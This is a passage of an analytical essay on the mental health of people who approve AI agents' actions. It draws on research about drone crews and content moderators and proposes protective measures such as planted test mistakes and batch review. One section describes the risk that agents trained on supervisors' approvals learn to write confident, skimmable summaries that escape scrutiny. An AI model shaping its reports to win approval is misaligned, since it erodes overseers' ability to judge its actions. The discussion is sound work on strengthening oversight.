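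Content moderators, who decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules, work at a pace closer to that of bulk approval. They often have 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). Its survey covered 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third scored at a level associated with clinical depression.

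The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of this distress came from the job. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, which suggests that pace was not the whole problem. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023) also found a range of symptoms in 11 moderators whose work exposed them to images of child sexual abuse. Most supervisors of AI agents will not have to see such material, so moderators' overall rate of distress is probably a poor forecast for them.

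The only study here that followed the same people over time found little change. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, surveyed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs. Among the 131 who answered at all three stages, average burnout rose from 16.9 in their first three months to 18.0 about a year later, on a scale from 10 to 50. Trauma symptoms from viewing other people's suffering did not rise significantly. This pattern fits the workload prediction, but a rise of about one point is very small. TaskUs employed the researchers, screened the moderators before hiring them and gave them a resilience programme, so moderators elsewhere may do worse.

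Burnout and moral injury may also be harder to separate than these comparisons assume. Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) argue in *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* that burnout in people who protect users of online platforms is often a sign of a deeper moral injury. If so, a survey could count someone as overworked when the real trouble is what the job has made them do. Their article calls for research but presents no new data.

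A company could test this by randomly choosing half its supervisors to receive far fewer requests, and measuring disabling exhaustion and disabling guilt or shame in everyone. Workload would not be the main cause of exhaustion if exhaustion barely fell with fewer requests, or if it followed the harm people had learned about more closely than their hours and number of requests. The prediction would also be wrong if disabling guilt or shame were more common than disabling exhaustion.

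### Moral injury will concentrate in people who learn of harm

Most supervisors will approve some bad actions without ever finding out. Most of the moral injury should occur among those who do find out that an action they approved harmed innocent people. In the 2018 interviews, bad reactions were associated with having seen civilian casualties, not with the number of strikes. By analogy, supervisors' guilt should depend less on how many actions they approved than on learning that one of those actions caused harm.

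Experiments on instructing a computer suggest how people could feel guilty only later. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), people pressed a key, after which a computer acted and produced a result. The study measured their immediate feeling of control with time estimates, as in the obedience experiments. They felt some control over the computer's action but not over the result. When asked afterwards, however, they judged that they had caused the result if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific.

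Didion and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Obhi and Hall, in which people shared a task with a computer. People's time estimates didn't show that they felt in control, but when told they had caused the outcome, they said they had. A supervisor might likewise feel almost nothing when she approves a command, then feel responsible when she sees it named in an incident report. These were harmless laboratory tasks, though, and approving an agent's idea may feel less like causing something than giving the instruction oneself does.

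*Conscientious Centaurs* compares the operator of an autonomous weapon to an infantry commander, who cannot control each Marine's actions but still feels responsible for them. A supervisor who approves an agent's plan is in a similar position if the agent later takes a harmful step that she never saw. The article also discusses moral luck, the problem that we judge people partly by results outside their control. Suppose two supervisors at different companies approve the same command with equal carelessness. It deletes an empty folder at the first company and the only copy of a patient's scans at the second, so only the second supervisor has a victim to think about.

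The article quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who supposes that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons "bore the burden of killing", and argues against this more hopeful view. Scharre could be right about machines that act without asking anyone, but a supervisor who has to approve an action still has a part in it.

Moral injury does not require a death, so supervisors of AI agents could suffer it even though most of what agents do cannot kill anyone. An agent could publish the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner, or stop a disabled person's benefits, and the supervisor who approved the action might feel that she had betrayed someone she was supposed to protect. Lesser mistakes, such as deleting a colleague's test data, may be embarrassing or costly but are unlikely to violate the supervisor's deepest beliefs.

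A harder objection to answer is that people may not suffer moral injury from harm they don't see. Drone crews watch the aftermath, and the 2018 result concerned casualties they had seen. Even Bennet Miller, who learned from a list of names that his team had killed the wrong man, had earlier watched that man play with his children. No study has tested whether reading a report about harm to strangers can have the same effect. It is plausible, because feeling responsible is associated with moral injury, but the crews who felt responsible had usually been watching too.

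The drone evidence suggests that supervisors who learn of the harm they approved will suffer lasting moral injury as a result. Researchers could test this by following supervisors who approved similar harmful actions, some of whom later learned of the results. The prediction would be wrong if moral injury was equally common in those who never learned, or if those who learned recovered within days.

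### A worked example with 44,000 requests a year

Suppose a supervisor answers 200 requests a day for 220 days a year, or 44,000 in all. One in 1,000 is dangerous, and she catches 13.6% of those, like the testers in Anthropic's study. She therefore stops about six dangerous actions and approves 38. If 5% of those 38 do serious harm to someone, and she learns of half the cases, the expected number of potentially morally injurious events is

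44,000 × 0.001 × 0.864 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.95

or about one a year. Only the 13.6% comes from a measurement. The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Changed assumption | Events a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| 4,400 requests a year | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 requests is dangerous | 0.10 |
| 1 in 100 requests is dangerous | 9.5 |
| She catches 5% of dangerous requests | 1.0 |
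| She catches 60% | 0.44 |
| 1% of missed dangers do serious harm | 0.19 |
| 20% of missed dangers do serious harm | 3.8 |
| She learns of 10% of the serious harm | 0.19 |
| She learns of all of it | 1.9 |

A supervisor who catches 60% of dangerous requests instead of 13.6% only cuts the number of events by about half, while a tenfold change in how often the agent proposes something dangerous changes that number tenfold. If dangerous requests and serious harm were both ten times rarer than the example assumes, she would have one event in about a century.

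In Griffin and colleagues' survey, only roughly one in eight people who reported a potentially morally injurious event had probable moral injury. If such events happened to supervisors at random, at a rate of 0.95 a year each, about 61% of supervisors would have at least one in a given year. If one in eight of those developed a moral injury, about 8% of all supervisors would be injured. This is probably too high, because the events in the survey included combat and medical emergencies. Even this estimate is well below the 20% of drone crew members with high exhaustion.

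The risk would vary between supervisors. A developer working on an unreleased game might approve thousands of commands without hurting anyone, while a colleague with access to a hospital's live database could do serious harm with one approval.

Automatic checks could also reduce exhaustion without reducing moral injury. Suppose a check refers 880 of the 44,000 requests to the supervisor, including 35 of the 44 dangerous ones, and she catches 60% of those. She then approves 14 dangerous actions instead of 38, and the expected number of events falls to 0.35 a year. But if the check mainly refers high-stakes actions, a mistake is more likely to hurt someone. If the serious-harm rate is 15% instead of 5%, the expected number returns to about one a year, although she reviews 98% fewer requests.

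### Supervisors with only nominal control will feel betrayed

When an approved action hurts someone, a supervisor can blame herself for approving it or blame her leaders for giving her no real chance to stop it. If her control is only nominal, the blame should shift from herself towards her leaders. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this prediction.

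The researchers asked 274 people to monitor videos of an autonomous delivery drone that ran into ten emergencies. In each one, the screen listed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system left either all six available or only four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more, but people with two felt about as responsible as people with six.

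The screen with one action resembles an approval prompt because both offer a proposal to accept or reject. But rejecting everything could not save the drone, and participants across all the groups rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions. A supervisor whose veto can prevent harm might feel more responsible than they did. The participants with one action did not compensate by holding the system's developer more responsible. The researchers did not ask about the organisation that had set up the job, at which any feeling of betrayal would be directed.

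Outsiders may judge the supervisor more harshly than she judges herself. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that people considered supervisors more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI system or robot was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI than to one who works with another human. A supervisor with only nominal control could therefore feel that she had no choice while others, including her employer, treat her as the person who decided.

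Staff who make and enforce safety rules at online platforms describe something close to this. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 of them, mostly managers and other mid-level staff, for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. The interviewees felt heavily responsible for users but had limited power to protect them. One had believed that the team was pushing society forward, then concluded that this was true only "as long as it benefited the business". Another, who was often disillusioned, said the resilience he had needed to build up was "not to do with the content".

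Skeadas and colleagues would call some of these experiences moral injury, particularly when a company knows about a preventable harm and decides other things matter more. They may be too quick to use the term. They write that at least half of combat veterans show signs of moral injury, but that is close to the share of Griffin and colleagues' respondents who had only been exposed to a potentially injurious event. Disillusion with an employer is also common in jobs where nobody has been hurt.

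Whether people feel betrayed may depend on how much they trusted the organisation. Soldiers have to trust their leaders with their lives. A contractor who reviews payments may expect only a fee from the client, like the interviewee who told Shulruff and Menking, "I'm here as a mercenary." Nominal control might leave such a person feeling cynical or indifferent instead of betrayed.

A fair test would compare supervisors after similar incidents, some of whom had enough time and authority to stop the action and some of whom did not. If both groups felt equally betrayed, that would count strongly against the idea that having control in name only causes the feeling.

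### Cynical supervisors will approve too much, and guilty ones too little

A cynical supervisor has little reason to object. To veto a request, she has to read it closely, explain what is wrong and perhaps delay her own project, but she can approve it with one click. A drone crew, by contrast, has to do a great deal of work to fire. Supervisors may therefore be more inclined to approve requests than crews are to fire.

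This applies to cynicism about the job. But a supervisor who distrusts the AI agent may veto more of its actions, so researchers would need to ask cynical supervisors what they doubt.

Guilt should usually make supervisors slower to approve an agent's requests. Someone who once approved a command that erased patients' records will probably hesitate over the next request to delete anything. Drone crew members can also feel guilty about waiting too long to strike, but supervisors of AI agents will seldom feel this kind of guilt, because delaying a software update rarely kills anyone. Where a delay could be deadly, as when an agent sends ambulances, guilt might make a supervisor approve faster.

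A supervisor may veto more actions after an incident because they have learned from it, so the increase alone doesn't prove that guilt has distorted their judgement. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said there was a "right way to be wrong", which was to make the mistakes the team would regret least. A supervisor who becomes stricter about deleting live data may have learned to do this.

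Supervisors who feel guilty may also stop reviewing requests, and they can do so more easily than the drone crew members who quietly rearranged their flights. A supervisor can tell the software not to ask again, leave decisions to an automatic check or let a colleague take the risky requests. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who relied more on avoidance, such as denial or substance use, were more distressed, but their survey cannot show whether avoidance caused the distress or resulted from it. An employer who looked only at the decisions a supervisor made would miss those she handed off.

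Nobody has measured cynicism or guilt in supervisors and then tested their decisions, so these are among the least certain of the predictions. A company could test them by planting dangerous requests among harmless ones that look similar, then comparing the vetoes of supervisors with similar workloads but different scores for guilt and cynicism. The predictions would fail if cynical supervisors blocked as many dangerous requests as their colleagues, or if supervisors who felt more guilt neither blocked more harmless requests nor passed more of them on.

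### The most conscientious may leave first

A supervisor who reads every request will have more reasons to leave than a colleague who approves without looking. She will finish fewer requests, so if the company sets a quota, she has to work longer or check less carefully than she thinks is right. She is also more likely to go back and discover what an earlier approval did.

The evidence for this is thin. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that the drone personnel with the worst experiences may be the most likely to leave, but they could not check this. In Savio and colleagues' figures, the 180 moderators missing from the last stage had started with an average burnout score of about 18.0, compared with 16.9 for those who stayed. The difference is small, and some of the 180 were missing only because they had joined too late or skipped the survey. A high burnout score also doesn't show that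 someone was conscientious.

Conscience can also keep people in a job. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees found it hard to take time off from reviewing harmful material because "if I don't look at it, a lot of other people will see it." People like her may stay until they are exhausted, while less committed colleagues find easier work. Almost all the 47 people interviewed still worked in the technology industry, so the study provides little evidence about those who had left it.

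Differences in who takes these jobs make the drone evidence harder to apply to supervisors of AI agents. Drone crews volunteered for the armed forces and met medical and psychological standards, and TaskUs also screened its moderators. Many supervisors of AI agents will not have been screened, because supervision was added to a job they already had. They may be more vulnerable than the people in these studies, but they can usually resign more easily than members of the armed forces. Reviewing work also doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

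If careful supervisors do leave first, the team could catch far fewer dangerous requests. In a hypothetical team of ten, five people catch 60% of dangerous requests and the other five catch 10%, for an average of 35%. If three of the careful reviewers leave and the company does not replace them, the remaining seven catch 24% on average. Each also has 43% more requests to answer, which may push the two remaining careful reviewers to check less or leave as well.

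An employer could find out whether conscientious people leave first by testing how well new supervisors catch planted dangers and recording who is still in the job two years later. If the best reviewers stayed as long as the worst, the answer would be no. The test would have to come before the supervisors began work, because someone who has spent months approving requests may be less careful than when she was hired.

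## What protects crews, and what might protect supervisors

The US Air Force has tried several measures to protect drone crews and intelligence analysts, including shorter shifts and psychologists who work inside the unit. Hardly anyone has tested these measures against a comparison group. There is even less evidence about what protects supervisors of AI agents, so most of what follows about them is inference.

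### Support from leaders and colleagues

In an online survey of 905 active-duty Air Force drone operators, those under more strain from the demands of their role reported more burnout and less job satisfaction. The researchers concluded that more support from team members and leaders could be a promising way to reduce the damage. But a one-time survey cannot show whether the lack of support or the burnout came first.

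Support may help less with moral injury. In the 2026 data from Colon Rivera and colleagues, support, especially from leaders, was linked mainly to feelings of betrayal rather than to distress about what people had done or witnessed. This makes sense, because a good leader can be honest about a bad strike but can't undo it. The link may also partly reflect overlap between the questionnaires, since one covers how supportive leaders are and the other covers whether people feel betrayed by leaders they once trusted.

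The researchers also looked for buffering, in which support helps most when exposure is heaviest. In an invented example, poorly supported crew members score 10 for moral injury after a few distressing events and 20 after many, while well-supported ones go only from 10 to 13. Some results fitted this pattern, but others were more complicated and may reflect a "reverse buffer", in which exposure does more harm to people with good support. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that this could happen because close relationships take effort to keep up and people may dread disappointing colleagues and leaders they value.

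Supervisors of AI agents would probably need a leader's support most after an incident. If a supervisor had only ten seconds to judge a request, her leader could say so openly instead of letting others blame her. This support would do little good if she still had ten seconds to judge the next request. Many supervisors also work alone, so their employers would have to create the peer support that drone crews get from sharing a room, perhaps through a weekly meeting about difficult requests.

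### Shorter shifts and more staff

The best evidence on schedules comes from the Air Force's 480th Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Wing, whose analysts study drone video and other intelligence. The wing's medical team noticed that analysts grew tired and distracted towards the end of shifts longer than eight hours. With briefings, a 12-hour shift took 14 hours. Holstein, in *Airmen Resiliency Team provides 480th ISR Wing with medical, psychological and spiritual care*, reports that one site replaced many of its 12-hour shifts with eight-hour ones for a six-month trial. Errors fell by 6%, output rose, and the wing began making the change everywhere. Holstein gives no figures for a site that kept the old schedule, so something else could explain such a small fall in errors.

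Shorter shifts require more people. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is 2.8 people working 60 hours each or 4.2 people working 40, not counting leave. In *Fortifying Remote Warriors*, Tennies (2019), an Air Force captain, argues for enough staff to allow eight-hour days and weeks of less than 50 hours. He also suggests passing missions between bases in different time zones so that fewer people work at night. Ideally, he would limit tours to two years, because the risk of distress is higher after that. In 2017 the 480th Wing began letting analysts leave shift work temporarily to train and recover, but the wing had no results yet when he wrote.

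A company with offices on several continents could likewise send its agents' requests to whichever office is in daytime, if supervisors told the next shift what each agent had been doing. But the company might cancel out the benefit by adding work. Blair and House warn that the Air Force should use new drone crews to relieve exhausted squadrons, not to fly more missions. Similarly, if an employer hires a second supervisor and then doubles the number of agents, each supervisor has as many agents to oversee as the first did alone.

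### Debriefings, chaplains and clinicians

Blair and House recommend a formal debriefing after every shot, followed by time to talk informally with colleagues and enough sleep. In their experience, busy squadrons reviewed the angle and timing of a missile but rarely discussed what the killing meant to the crew. Some crews could no longer remember everyone they had killed. Blair and House also recommend at least two weeks' leave at a time, preferably with friends, and periods when a whole unit stands down from combat.

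No study appears to have tested whether these debriefings prevent moral injury. A Cochrane review by Rose and colleagues (2002) found that single-session psychological debriefing, in which a counsellor asks people to go over a traumatic event soon afterwards, did not prevent PTSD. A squadron's own debriefing is different because it also reviews the work and takes place among people who know each other, but that doesn't show that it helps.

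Some units have their own psychologists, doctors and chaplains, whose security clearances let crews talk to them about classified work. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* (Sixta Rinehart, 2026) describes such a team at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The team offers presentations on the psychology of killing and on why a strike occurs. Units often request these presentations but do not have to attend. Sixta Rinehart recommends giving carers access to the details of a unit's missions when they join it.

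The published evidence for these teams is weak. Holstein reports that the 480th Wing had no suicides in 2016, the year after its team started work, and the Air Force Medical Service quotes a wing psychologist who said there had been none in two years. Suicides are too rare for this to show much. A wing of 5,000 people with a suicide rate of 25 per 100,000 a year would have no suicides in about 29% of years even if the team had no effect.

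The 480th ISR Wing's instruction governing these teams, *Airman Resiliency Team (ART)* (2026), credits them with better survey results on moral injury, exhaustion and distress, but contains no figures. No controlled study of embedded care in drone or analyst units appears to exist. The nearest evidence is from deployed troops. The review *Leveraging non-specialty personnel for mental health support in large-scale combat operations* cites research in which combat stress teams reduced stress and helped people return to duty.

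Crew members may also hold back because what they say is not always confidential. Under the 480th Wing's instruction, conversations with the psychologists are legally privileged only if their purpose is diagnosis or treatment, so coaching is not covered. The teams must also tell leaders about significant concerns over safety, readiness or security clearances. Someone who fears losing a clearance might prefer the chaplain, who must have a private office for privileged conversations.

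Supervisors of AI agents could face a similar obstacle if a confidentiality agreement stops them from discussing an incident. A company could provide an independent counsellor who is allowed to hear the details and doesn't report to the supervisor's manager. In *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field*, Duque relays military clinicians' suggestion to use cognitive processing therapy for drone crews who feel guilty. The therapy helps patients examine beliefs such as "I should have known". Duque reports no results from using it with crews, but it might suit a supervisor who blames herself for something she couldn't have seen on her screen.

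Employers can also help people before they start the job. Tennies describes an analyst who had told her recruiter that she liked art and photography. The recruiter said that analysing imagery was "like working with photography", but some of the judgements she had to make could lead to a strike. After one decision, which was correct, she could not stop thinking about how many people might have died if she had been wrong. Employers could avoid the recruiter's mistake by telling prospective supervisors what kinds of harm their approvals might cause, and letting them turn the job down.

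### Agreeing with the decision to strike

Blair and House think crews cope better when they can "personally ratify the moral logic of the strike order". During quiet hours watching a target, crews who had enough information and felt safe speaking openly discussed whether the man should die. Blair and House therefore want leaders to explain who the target is and whom he threatens, teach moral reasoning throughout a career, and give crews time to think.

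Blair and House offer no comparison with crews who knew less. If they are right, agreement may protect a crew's conscience but also make the crew keener to fire. A crew that is sure its target deserves to die may be slower to notice that it has the wrong man. Blair and House write that shared determination sometimes gave crews a decisive edge, and Blair recalls a shouting match in an operations centre with someone who doubted a target that he found compelling.

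A crew's agreement is a weak check on a strike if leaders present only the case for killing. Crews would also need to hear about doubts and gaps in the intelligence, and be able to act on their disagreement. Some might then feel worse about strikes that went ahead, but they would be better able to stop a bad one.

The equivalent for supervisors of AI agents would be a request that explains the action's purpose, whom it could harm and what remains uncertain. But the agent often writes that explanation, so a supervisor who relies on it is judging the action by the agent's own justification.

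### How oversight can wear down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over more of the work, its supervisor loses practice, as Bainbridge warned, and also loses track of what is happening. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do exactly what its plan describes. If developers then train the agent on her approvals, it may learn, without anyone intending it, to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. She checks those even less carefully, so her approvals become a worse guide to whether the agent acted well.

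The evidence for the first part of this cycle is mixed, and much of it concerns people who use AI to do their work, not people who supervise it. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about people who approve commands. They present the training loop as a risk but do not show that it happens.

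They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. These are good reasons not to count on adaptation, though experience could still help.

Their remedies for employers include:

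- enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes tasks among several people
- rotation between different tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI
- regular practice at the underlying work without AI
- separate roles, so that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it
- rewards for careful review in place of targets for output

Breaks, rotation and separate roles don't depend on a supervisor noticing that she is tired. What people do in a break may matter less. In an experiment reported in *Awe versus aww*, more than 300 experienced content moderators judged 200 invented posts, with pictures of baby animals or landscapes in their breaks. The pictures mostly didn't offset the distress, and people who had moderated for longer had a worse experience.

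Separating the roles has drawbacks. A developer who supervises her own agent wants the task finished, but she also knows what she asked for and can tell when the agent has misunderstood. An independent reviewer would miss some of those misunderstandings. A reviewer who did nothing but approve requests all day would also have a job more like that of the exhausted intelligence analysts. A company might get most of the benefit by requiring an independent reviewer only for actions that could seriously hurt someone.

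Practice without AI is easier to recommend, because it addresses the loss of skill directly. Half a day a week would take a tenth of a supervisor's time. An employer could check whether it was worth the time by comparing how many dangerous requests supervisors caught with and without the practice.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest making people think before they approve. A supervisor could record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" The researchers acknowledge that people may dislike systems that slow them down. If a question appeared 200 times a day, supervisors would probably learn to answer it without thinking, so such questions suit rare, serious decisions.

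### Fewer decisions and planted mistakes

A supervisor who gets 200 requests a day and spends ten seconds on each reviews for about 33 minutes. In the same time, she could spend more than three minutes on each of ten batches of 20 related actions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes at once, so that she can see how they fit together. People reject far more of Claude's plans than its individual commands, but nobody has shown that they catch more dangers by reviewing plans.

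Reviewing actions in batches works only when someone can undo them. An agent can draft 20 changes to a program and wait, but by the time a supervisor sees a batch of 20 payments, the money may have gone. Payments, deletions and messages to customers would still need approval beforehand. A careless approval can also do more harm in a larger batch, because one click can let through several mistakes.

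Employers can measure how well supervisors review actions by planting mistakes among them. Mitchell and colleagues call these mistakes canaries and suggest that a supervisor who misses one could get a break, a rotation or more training. The system must never run a planted action, even if the supervisor approves it.

Planted mistakes could also make the problems a supervisor has to catch less rare. The supervisor in the earlier example answers 1,000 requests a week, of which about one is dangerous. Four planted mistakes each workday would give her 21 problems to catch in 1,020 requests, or about one in 49. After four weeks, the employer would have 80 results. If she caught 60% of the planted mistakes, her true catch rate would probably be within about 11 percentage points of that figure.

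The tests also let a supervisor learn that she has made a mistake without anyone getting hurt. But she could pass them by refusing everything unusual, so the employer also needs to count the harmless requests she blocks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. A supervisor who expects punishment for each miss may see the tests as a trap, which would undermine the trust that protects against betrayal.

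### A right to refuse without penalty

Drone crews can often refuse to fire, but Campo's interviews suggest that refusing can damage their standing with colleagues. A formal right to refuse would therefore give crews little protection if those who used it lost flights, friends or promotion. No study has compared moral injury in crews with and without a protected right to refuse.

The closest evidence concerns airline pilots who need help with their mental health. Bråstad, Jonsäll-Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Factors associated with approaching Pilot Peer Support*, surveyed 4,494 commercial pilots in Europe about confidential, non-punitive support from other pilots. A "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment, featured in their key findings about pilots' attitudes to seeking this support. Asking a colleague for help differs from refusing an order, but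 both require a person to risk their career on a promise that nobody will punish them.

For supervisors of AI agents, the right to refuse would have to include a right to delay. A supervisor with a quota of 200 requests a day falls behind each time she stops to investigate one, even if her contract lets her veto any request. Employers could leave investigated requests out of the quota, or abolish the quota.

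A supervisor's refusal also needs to stay with the request. If the software passes a refused request to a colleague, the colleague should see who refused it and why. Otherwise he may approve it, and the supervisor who refused might later learn that the harm she tried to prevent happened anyway.

Some supervisors may become too cautious if they face no consequences for refusing. Where delay is dangerous, employers could have a second person review refusals quickly, without punishing the supervisor for raising a doubt.

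### Should supervisors see the harm?

Seeing civilian casualties was the clearest risk factor for bad reactions in drone crews. An employer could spare supervisors much of that distress by never telling them what their approvals did, but the supervisors would then have less chance to learn from mistakes and less reason to remember that a line of text can affect a real person.

Moderators and analysts have to view distressing material while they decide, because it is their evidence. Tennies notes that video analysts have to keep watching even during a rape or a beheading, since they might otherwise miss a critical detail. They also have to tell a rifle from a broomstick. Blair and House oppose blurring the picture for drone crews, arguing that it would make crews less accurate and would be a dishonest way to deal with killing.

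Tests with content moderators suggest milder changes can help. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tried altered images in a live review system at Google. Turning images grey reduced their emotional impact, but reviewers found full blurring difficult. In a later experiment, moderators became less accurate as a fixed blur got stronger. When they could reveal parts of the image themselves, the work upset them less and they remained as fast and accurate as before.

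Softening hateful comments has had mixed results. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 people moderated 100 comments for a fictional news site. Some versions of the system hid which group a comment attacked, reworded the insults, or did both and let participants click to see the original. The changes did not improve people's mood or reduce their fatigue, although many said in interviews that the system felt like a buffer. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every condition, and people who saw reworded insults caught slightly more of the hate speech.

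Participants who saw softened comments also rated the hatred as less severe, though they were no worse at deciding which comments to remove. Seeing harm as less severe could matter more for a supervisor who has to decide how urgently to act, or whether the possible harm justifies stopping a useful task. A request to "tidy inactive accounts" sounds much milder than one to cut off disabled people's benefits, even if the command is the same.

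For most supervisors of AI agents, the harm comes after the decision, so hiding it from them cannot make that decision worse, but it may make later ones worse. The table illustrates the possible effect using the earlier example of a supervisor who answers 44,000 requests a year. Of these, 44 are dangerous, and 5% of the dangerous requests she approves seriously harm someone. The table compares an employer that tells her about a tenth of the serious harm with one that tells her about all of it.

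| What the employer does | Dangerous requests she catches | Cases of serious harm a year | Cases she learns about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides most outcomes | 13.6% | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Reports every case, but she does not improve | 13.6% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Reports every case, and she improves | 60% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If reports of harm made her this much better, hiding them would spare her about 0.7 distressing discoveries a year but lead to about one more person being seriously harmed. If the reports did not make her better, telling her would add to her distress without protecting anyone. The 60% is an assumption, because no study has measured how much supervisors improve when they learn about harm they approved.

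The research on rare targets found that feedback after every decision can make people miss more targets. Supervisors may therefore learn more from a regular review that includes serious mistakes and planted ones than from constant messages confirming that each action was safe.

Hiding harm from supervisors can also fail. A supervisor may learn the truth from a news report or a lawsuit, and then discover that her employer had known for months. She would feel the guilt she was supposed to avoid and have a new reason to feel betrayed.

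Employers could tell a supervisor what happened, how many people it affected and what she could have noticed, but leave out photographs and names unless she asks for them. The experiments in which moderators controlled the blur offer some support for giving her that choice. But reading that a patient died may be just as painful without a picture, and nobody has tested whether leaving out the details prevents moral injury.
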